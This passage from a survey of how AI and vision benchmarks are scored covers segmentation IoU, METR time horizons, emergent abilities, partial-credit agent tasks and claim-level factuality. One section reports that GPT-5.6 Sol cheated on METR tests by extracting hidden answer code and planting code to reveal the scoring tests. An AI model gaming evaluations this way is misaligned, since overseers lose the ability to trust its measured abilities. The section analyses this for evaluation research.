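IoU_ci = |P_ci ∩ G_ci| / |P_ci ∪ G_ci|

IoU_c = (1/T) Σ_i IoU_ci

IA-mIoU = (1/N) Σ_c IoU_c

Semantic segmentation doesn't separate objects of the same class, so two adjacent sheep may form one predicted region. Mun and colleagues split such a region between the objects it overlaps. Each object gets the pixels that overlap it, plus a share of the leftover pixels proportional to that overlap. If a region covers 16 pixels of one sheep and 8 of another, the first sheep gets two thirds of the leftover pixels.

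A predicted region that touches no object of its class doesn't affect the IoU of that class. It lowers only the background score, and the background is usually so large that a small false region makes almost no difference. IA-mIoU therefore needs a separate check for false positives, because a model could improve its score by marking small, doubtful regions everywhere. Correct guesses would raise the score much more than wrong ones would lower it.

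#### Results on PASCAL VOC and PASCAL-B

Mun and colleagues tested nine methods that learn segmentation without full object outlines. These methods train on information that is easier to obtain, such as class labels for whole images, bounding boxes, or saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that stand out. On PASCAL VOC, the method with the highest mIoU, 72.7, scored only 14.7 on small objects. Another method had an mIoU of 70.4 but scored 23.2 on small objects.

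Even with the changed formula, the overall score barely showed the difference between these two methods. Their IA-mIoU was 60.5 and 60.7, partly because PASCAL VOC has few small objects. Mun and colleagues therefore also built a test set, PASCAL-B, with similar numbers of small, medium and large objects. They collected photographs of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes, almost all from LVIS, and two of the researchers spent two weeks removing those with annotation errors, such as missing objects. This left 15,263 of 35,242 photographs, from which they drew a balanced sample of 1,137.

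| Method | Extra training information | mIoU | IA-mIoU | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANA | boxes | 61.9 | 41.1 | 14.0 |
| RCA | saliency maps | 60.8 | 45.5 | 18.4 |
| EDAM | saliency maps | 60.4 | 45.2 | 19.4 |
| BBAM | boxes | 60.1 | 40.9 | 14.3 |
| NS-ROM | saliency maps | 58.9 | 43.6 | 16.2 |
| CLIM | text | 58.7 | 40.2 | 12.2 |
| AMN | none | 58.5 | 41.1 | 13.9 |
| CDA | none | 57.5 | 41.4 | 13.4 |
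| IRN | none | 56.1 | 41.0 | 15.8 |

BANA has the highest mIoU on PASCAL-B but ties for fifth place on IA-mIoU. IRN has the lowest mIoU but outperforms BANA on small objects. The rank correlation between mIoU and IA-mIoU, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.79 on PASCAL VOC and 0.38 on PASCAL-B.

The lower correlation may partly reflect chance, because six of the nine methods have an IA-mIoU between 40.2 and 41.4 and their order could easily change with a different sample of photographs. The advantage of the three methods trained with saliency maps is more convincing. They have the three highest IA-mIoU scores, at least 2 points ahead of the rest, and the three highest scores for small objects.

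A training experiment shows more directly how little mIoU responds to small objects. Ordinary training gives every pixel the same weight, so models also learn mostly from large objects. Mun and colleagues gave pixels in small regions up to five times the normal weight during the last part of training. Segmenter, a model trained on full outlines, then gained 16.7 points on small objects in PASCAL VOC, but its mIoU rose by only 0.6. A researcher who looked only at mIoU might well have discarded the change.

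### How sharper outlines changed the ranking on COCO

COCO's AP gives every object in a class the same weight in recall, so it doesn't have the pooling problem. But it depends on IoU, which can be low for a correct prediction if the reference mask is inaccurate.

COCO's annotators outlined objects by clicking points around them, which the tool joined with straight lines. The tool had no way to cut out holes, so the mask of a pair of scissors includes the empty space inside the handles. Annotators also disagreed about whether to leave out objects in front of the one they were outlining. Some drew a dining table as one solid shape, and others left out the plates.

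For COCO-ReM, Singh and colleagues redrew the masks with SAM, a model that outlines an object when a user indicates where it is. They inspected every mask in the validation set and corrected about 900 by hand. The median IoU between COCO's original masks and the redrawn ones was 0.84. If the new masks are right, a perfect detector scored against the original masks would fail COCO's three strictest thresholds on about half of these objects.

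Singh and colleagues scored 50 detectors on both COCO and COCO-ReM. All of them got a higher AP on COCO-ReM, although they had trained on COCO's original masks, and many pairs of models swapped order in the ranking. Mask2Former and OneFormer gained the most. They produce masks directly from the features of the whole image, whereas models such as ViTDet first draw a box and then outline the object inside it. A large ViTDet model beat a large Mask2Former model on COCO but lost to it on COCO-ReM. Mask2Former's outlines were visibly sharper, but this had done little to raise its score when it was measured against the original masks.

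To find out which corrections mattered, Singh and colleagues scored four strong models after each stage. These are the average results:

| Version of the validation set | Objects | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 36,781 | 49.6 |
| With redrawn masks | 36,781 | 57.3 |
| With objects from LVIS added | 41,168 | 55.6 |
| Final COCO-ReM | 40,689 | 55.5 |

The redrawn masks account for the whole increase. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the models did about equally well on COCO and COCO-ReM, but at 0.9 they scored about 16 points higher on COCO-ReM. Adding the missing objects lowered AP by 1.7 points, even though it must have turned some false positives into true positives. Singh and colleagues suspect the larger number of objects is responsible, because AP tends to be higher on smaller test sets. Another possibility is that the added objects are harder to detect, since COCO's annotators missed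 many of them.

Although COCO-ReM has better masks, AP was lower on it than on the original COCO validation set for 11 of the 80 classes, including scissors and dining tables. The detectors had learned from COCO's training masks to fill in the holes in scissors and to include the plates on a table, which counted as correct on the original validation set.

The new ranking depends partly on SAM, since a detector whose outlines resemble SAM's has an advantage on COCO-ReM. Singh and colleagues cite some independent support for SAM's outlines, a test by SAM's developers in which human raters consistently preferred its masks to those of a ViTDet model with a higher AP on COCO. This makes it less likely that the changes in rank merely reflect SAM's style. It is less clear how much small objects contributed to these changes, because Singh and colleagues don't report results by object size. A one-pixel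 error in an outline lowers the overlap score more for a small object than for a large one, so redrawing the masks could have affected small objects most.

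## Task length in agent benchmarks

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and work through a problem in many steps. In tests of agents, the closest thing to object size is task length, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. None of the work on agents described below makes this comparison, so the analogy is untested.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the best-known measure from the research non-profit METR. This is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that an agent with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

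### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks under the same conditions as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If there are no usable times, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.

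The agent then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the task's length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from 15 to 30 minutes counts as the same step as going from 4 to 8 hours. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

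80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent passes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Multiplying the task length by 16 divides the odds by 16, so β is 1. The odds are even at four times 15 minutes, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes. For 30-minute tasks, the curve predicts a success rate of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

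With more than two lengths, no curve of this kind is likely to match every result, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also groups similar tasks into families and weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one. This is a compromise between a micro average, which weights all tasks equally and would count the larger family 16 times as much, and a macro average, which weights all families equally.

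A plain success rate depends on the mix of task lengths, much as a detector's overall AP depends on the mix of object sizes. The agent in the example would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of 15-minute and 4-hour tasks, and 74% if nine tenths of the tasks took 15 minutes. Its horizon would be one hour on both tests. The curve can remove the effect of the mix only if success follows the curve and the test has enough tasks near the horizon to locate it.

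### What the shortest tasks contribute

The first version of METR's suite had 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each. The other 66 were new tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, called software atomic actions (SWAA). One is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

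Kwa and colleagues added these short tasks to measure old models. GPT-3 failed every HCAST task, so without shorter tasks they could have shown only that its horizon was very low. On SWAA, GPT-2 scored 40%, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%, so METR could extend its trend back to 2019. METR's usual set-up for timing people adds seconds or even tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for tasks this short. METR employees therefore did them in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they answered.

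SWAA made up 39% of the tasks in the first suite, but its 66 tasks had much less influence because they belong to only five families. Under the 1/√n rule, they carry at most as much weight as 18 unrelated tasks, or roughly a quarter of the total. Current models pass nearly all of them, so they provide little information about those models. Dropping SWAA changes the results by less than 10%, according to METR's March note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

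There are also few tasks longer than those in SWAA but shorter than most in HCAST, which mainly take more than four minutes. This makes horizons of a minute or two hard to measure, and it affected measurements of early versions of GPT-4, whose horizons were only a few minutes.

### Too few long tasks

The shortage is worse among long tasks. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks: 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30 hours.

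| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals for the last two models extend well beyond the longest task in the suite. METR has no results on tasks that long, so the upper ends of these intervals depend on the shape of the curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do in order to put an upper bound on the model's ability, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

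A small change in the pass rate on short tasks can have a large effect on an extrapolated horizon. Suppose a suite has only one-hour and four-hour tasks, and an agent passes 94% of the one-hour tasks (odds of 16 to 1) and 80% of the four-hour tasks (4 to 1). The fitted curve has a β of 1 and reaches 50% at 16 hours. If the agent had passed only 89% of the one-hour tasks (8 to 1) and still 80% of the four-hour tasks, β would be 0.5 and the estimated horizon would be 64 hours, four times as long despite the worse performance.

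METR found a milder form of this effect in its real data. When it changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. But its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect when results improve.

A mistake in METR's software had also flattened the curves. The fitting procedure included a penalty that grew with β, which biased the fits toward shallow curves. For strong models, a shallower curve usually crosses 50% at a greater task length. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the table predate the correction.

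METR thinks the choice of tasks in the suite matters more than any of this. According to its March note, removing the 34 publicly available tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR traced the drop to RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of the five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. If so, the high scores were genuine, and a handful of tasks moved the estimate by almost five hours.

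#### Errors in the lengths

Task length is a kind of label, and it can be wrong. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and concluded that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. For estimated lengths, the factor is four, so a task estimated at 16 hours could plausibly take from 4 to 64 hours.

The errors may not cancel out. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the recorded lengths of long tasks were too short, because METR counts only successful attempts. People often failed these tasks, and those who succeeded may have been unusually fast. In its March note, METR argues the opposite, that many of the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably in that group because their lengths were overestimated. The second argument seems stronger for Time Horizon 1.1, since 26 of the 31 longest tasks have estimated lengths, and the first argument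 doesn't apply to estimates. A simulation by METR suggests that correcting for these errors would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

### Changing the tasks changes the trend

The move from the first suite to Time Horizon 1.1 showed how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then tested 14 models again. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this had a relatively small effect.

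With METR's new tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and from 5.4 to 3.5. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made progress look faster. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though both figures were based on mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The seven models for which METR lists both estimates stayed in the same order.

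METR has since moved further away from the old suite. In September 2026, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new capability results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are estimated to take humans much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

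Long tasks are hard to add without also changing the kind of task. Kwa and colleagues expected that realistic difficult tasks would often need a person to grade them, whereas a program scores everything in the original suite. If a model does worse on the new tasks, the cause could be their length, their open-endedness or the grading. Scoring already affects results on the original suite, where GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR (2026) treats cheating.

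### The difficulty bands of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real problems in open-source software projects such as Django. It groups them into four bands by annotators' estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Only 3 of the 500 tasks are in the top band, which covers tasks longer than four hours, so a model could fail all three and still score 99.4%.

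To calculate horizons from this benchmark, Kwa and colleagues assigned each band a single length, the geometric mean of its limits, using 16 hours as the upper limit of the top band. They checked the bands by timing people on six tasks.

| Band | Length used | Measured times |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | none |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours on both tasks |
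| Over 4 hours | 8 hours | none |

METR timed people on six tasks, and three of the four in the shortest band took longer than the band's upper limit. Six tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the people timed didn't know the code as well as the engineer the annotators had in mind. But if the easy tasks really take longer than labeled, the benchmark understates the horizons of weak models, which succeed mainly on those tasks.

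The results for models from 2024 fit this explanation. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. o1, a stronger model, had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified but every 143 days on METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues think the inaccurate lengths may account for part of the difference.

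### How task length differs from object size

Small objects are hard to detect, but short tasks are usually easy, so the equivalent of a small object is a long task. Leaving small objects out of a detection test tends to raise scores, while leaving short tasks out of an agent test lowers the success rate. Over 40% of the objects in COCO are small, but only 2% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take 16 hours or more, so COCO has a much larger share of examples at its hard end.

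Small objects are hard to detect because they occupy few pixels, whereas long tasks are hard because they offer more chances to go wrong, even when the agent has all the information it needs. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and never recovers from an error has only a 48% chance of completing seven steps. Real agents can recover, and they have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

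The length of a task, unlike an object's size in pixels, depends on who measures it by doing the work. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models performed roughly as METR would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than it would expect from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a capable newcomer two hours, though an experienced employee might finish it much faster.

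Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for "messiness", which includes unclear feedback and mistakes that can't be undone, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Longer tasks tended to be messier, so messiness may explain part of the apparent effect of length.

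Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows them as equal steps. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight line did, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

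METR's way of timing people may partly explain the flat stretch. In a small sample of recordings of 5-to-15-minute tasks, Kwa and colleagues saw people spend between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task could therefore give a model few more chances to make a mistake than a three-minute task.

A logistic curve can also miss a sudden drop in success. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four hours. The fitted horizon was 59 minutes, shorter than the one-to-two-hour tasks that the model usually passed. METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long at the time, so the drop may have been due more to those particular tasks than to their length.

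## Scoring whole tasks, steps or single claims

METR marks every attempt at a task as a pass or a fail, so an agent that repairs nine of ten bugs can get the same result as one that repairs none. A test could instead award a point for each bug. Anyone building a test for language models must choose the smallest unit that can earn or lose a point, such as a whole task, a step, a factual claim or a single token (a word or part of a word). They must also decide how many outcomes a unit can have, because some results are neither clear successes nor clear failures.

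### Exact match and sudden improvements

Exact matching scores the whole answer as one unit. If the correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
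| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

If a task has ten steps and errors are independent, raising a model's per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of its five mistakes on average, but raises its exact-match score by only 11 points. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another one and a half mistakes and adds 49 points. A chart of exact-match scores would therefore show a small rise followed by a much larger one, even though the first improvement removed twice as many mistakes.

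Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this effect explains many "emergent abilities", which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family was a well-known example. Sudden jumps matter for safety because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Their explanation starts from the loss per token, which is high when a model gives little probability to the correct next token. For illustration, they let it fall smoothly with the number of parameters N, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. For an answer of L tokens,

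loss = (N/c)^α

p = e^(−loss)

exact match ≈ p^L

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The last two lines describe the same answers. As N grows, exact match on long answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply, while the number of wrong tokens falls gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the jumps disappeared. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Small test sets can hide such low accuracy. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about an 82% chance of scoring zero on 200 questions, so a researcher could easily conclude that it can't do the task at all.

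They then looked at a published list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under exact match or under a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the correct option gets the highest probability. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems if most of the tasks were scored with those two rules anyway. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a Google model that had shown sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks. The sudden gains disappeared under the Brier score, which considers the probability given to each option.

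Schaeffer and colleagues also produced the effect in image models. A small network's accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits rose smoothly as the network grew. When they gave credit only if the network classified every digit in a set of up to ten correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size.

### Jumps under continuous measures

These results show that a scoring rule can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump, but not that every jump arises this way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

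Several replies looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all improved markedly once the loss fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words a model produced.

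*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a continuous counterpart of exact match, the loss on the worst token in the answer. One bad token still gives the whole answer a bad score, but there is no pass/fail threshold. The researchers trained addition models repeatedly from different random starting points, and the results still fell into separate clusters. This jump is between training runs, and whether the average over runs also jumps with model size depends on how quickly the share of successful runs grows.

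The statistics behind the original argument have also drawn criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues used an "emergence score", which divides the total improvement by the typical change from one model size to the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That score is too low for the improvement to count as emergent, although the last step, from 20% to 90%, is obviously a jump.

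The suddenness of emergent abilities is still contested (*Agentic Large Language Models*, October 2026). Both sides can be right about different tasks. The replies make a good case that some jumps are real, but they cover too few tasks to establish how many of the jumps reported before 2023 were real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the part of the data examined.

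A jump caused by the metric can also matter in practice. An invoice total with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs that total, so for them the model goes from useless to useful over a narrow range of p. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task.

### Finished workflows and partial credit

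*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 office and creative tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, look up personal details in an earlier report, and react to an email that arrives while it works.

The first OSWorld benchmark scored each task as pass or fail, and its tasks took people about two minutes. The team considered this scoring too coarse for long tasks, because an agent that does nearly everything but skips a final check gets the same zero as one that does nothing. OSWorld 2.0 therefore has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A program, or sometimes a language model with a checklist, checks the computer's final state against all of them, in no fixed order.

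If s_i is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, the two scores are

partial score = (1/N) Σ s_i

full completion = share of tasks with s_i = 1

*RSIAgent* (2026), which tests an agent on a later version of the benchmark, gives these formulas. Each task has the same weight however many checkpoints it contains, much as per-object IoU gives small and large objects the same weight. Pooling all the checkpoints would give more weight to tasks with more of them.

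The following table lists both scores for each model. In the "batched" setting, a model can take several actions per step. The last column is calculated as (partial − completed) / (100 − completed).

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
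| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3, single actions | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6, single actions | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, single actions | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

Among the batched results, Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 5 points on full completion and trails it by 0.6 points on partial credit. The partial-credit gap is too small to mean much, and the completion gap comes from only five or six tasks. Still, the two models seem to earn their points differently, with Opus 4.7 finishing more tasks and GPT-5.5 getting further on those it doesn't finish.

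The scoring rule also affects conclusions about the settings. Batching raised Opus 4.7's full completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2% but left its partial score almost unchanged, so a developer who looked only at partial credit would see no reason to use batching.

The formula for exact match greatly underestimates the completion rate here. If Opus 4.8 had a 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints, it would complete about one task in ten million. It completed a fifth of them, so the checkpoints it passed must be concentrated in certain tasks. One would expect this if some tasks are much easier than others and one misunderstanding can cause an agent to fail several checkpoints.

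Full-completion scores can't distinguish between systems when none of them finishes a task. None of the models the team compared by task length completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Partial scores stayed high on long tasks, so they can still distinguish an agent that nearly finishes from one that goes wrong early.

Partial scores depend on which checkpoints the builders choose. Adding ten easy ones, such as opening the right program, would raise every agent's score without making the agents more capable. Two people therefore attempted each OSWorld 2.0 task and checked that the checkpoints covered the main work with balanced weights. The team also looked for credit that an agent could earn without doing what the user asked. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route and the scoring program checks only the places along the way, a driving route might pass.

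### Outcomes that are neither pass nor fail

Some attempts don't fit either category. METR (2026) had this problem when testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model cheated, by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it.

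If an agent solves four tasks honestly, fails four and cheats on two, its success rate is 40% when evaluators count cheating as failure, 60% when they count it as success, and 50% when they discard those two attempts. This choice had a far larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, because METR has few long tasks to constrain its curve.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
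|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This measures what the model achieved within the rules, which may be less than it could have achieved, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model got past the scoring program, rather than the skill the task was meant to test.

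Discarding the attempts is neutral only if the model would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It would be useful to report the rate of cheating separately, since scoring cheating as a pass or a fail hides how often it happened.

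Technical faults raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In *RSIAgent*, one of 82 OSWorld tasks had no valid score because its setup had failed. The researchers counted it as zero, which lowers the total by at most 1.2 points.

When a scale has more outcomes, its designers must decide how many points each one earns. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives a factual claim 1 point if it is supported, 0.5 if it is partially supported, and 0 if it is unsupported or uncertain. For whole answers, "uncertain" earns 0.25, because a hedged answer may still tell the reader something. The researchers warn that the two scales aren't directly comparable.

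### Splitting an answer into claims

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, studied in Paris, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and died in London" is true except for the place of death, which was in France. A test that scores whole sentences gives it 0 out of 1, while a test that scores single claims gives it 4 out of 5, counting each Nobel Prize as a separate claim.

The number of claims isn't fixed, though. If the two prizes count as one claim, the score is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If "she died" and the place count as separate claims, it is 5 out of 6, or 83%.

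FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularized the scoring of single claims. A language model splits each sentence into claims, a second step checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports. Errors in the splitting therefore lower the score of the model that wrote the text.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much the method of splitting text into claims matters. They took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and split the same texts in seven ways. Depending on the method, the average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the average number of claims per biography from 20 to 44.

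Most of that range comes from one method based on grammatical analysis, which often produced nonsense. For example, it turned "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". The other six methods gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%. The method with the most claims and the one with the fewest both scored 33.0%, so finer splitting doesn't necessarily raise or lower the average.

The ranking of the 12 models was also fairly stable. GPT-4 came first with all six of the better methods but fell to third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, with the grammatical method. Models with closer scores changed places more easily. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT 44.0% to 40.1% with the finest splitting but lost 42.8% to 43.2% with the coarsest. These models are from 2023 or earlier, but the problem lies in the measurement, so it would affect newer models too.

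### Context and qualifications

A claim can lose its meaning when cut out of a sentence. No one can check "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, tested ways of restoring the context on the same collection of biographies.

| What the checking step received | Claims per biography | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims alone | 43.5 | 33.0% |
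| Claims, with the original sentence as context | 43.5 | 41.5% |
| Claims rewritten to include the context | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Claims, with the rewritten versions as context | 43.5 | 46.4% |
| Claims split from a rewritten sentence, with that sentence as context | 45.5 | 61.5% |

The first four rows use the same claims, so the 13-point difference comes entirely from the context and how the checker used it. The last method can repeat a fact such as "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" for several sentences, which inflates the score if the fact is true. But a filter that removed repeated and uninformative claims lowered the result only to 59.2%, so repetition probably isn't the main cause. *MedScore* (2025) also found that the scores of medical answers depended greatly on the checking method.

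Dates and other qualifications pose a further problem. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this sentence is scored as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua scores the population, the year and the exclusion as separate units, so a sentence with only the year wrong scores 2 out of 3.

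They compared their scores with human ones on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, scores for whole claims differed from the human scores by 9 to 10 percentage points and scores for the smaller units by about 8, depending on the language model that did the splitting and checking. The human scores were themselves shares of very small claims, which favors the finer method. Partial credit is also not always deserved. If a model wrote that France had 64.5 million people in 1800, the population figure would be false for that year, so two thirds of a point would be too much credit.

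Splitting can also reintroduce the problem of exact match when one rejected part is enough to reject the whole claim. Liu and colleagues used this rule on short claims that came with their own evidence, because each claim needed a single verdict. If a true claim has five parts and the checker accepts each with an independent probability of 95%, it accepts the whole claim only 77% of the time. In their tests, checking each claim without splitting it gave the best overall results, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 87.6% against 83.5% for TriQua with one language model and 86.2% against 85.9% with another. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that finer splitting didn't always improve the scoring of summaries.

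Unit size can also affect how models compare on citations. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that larger models tend to draw on longer passages and lose the most when each citation must be a single sentence. A benchmark with one fixed citation length can therefore rank models wrongly.

### What each kind of score can support

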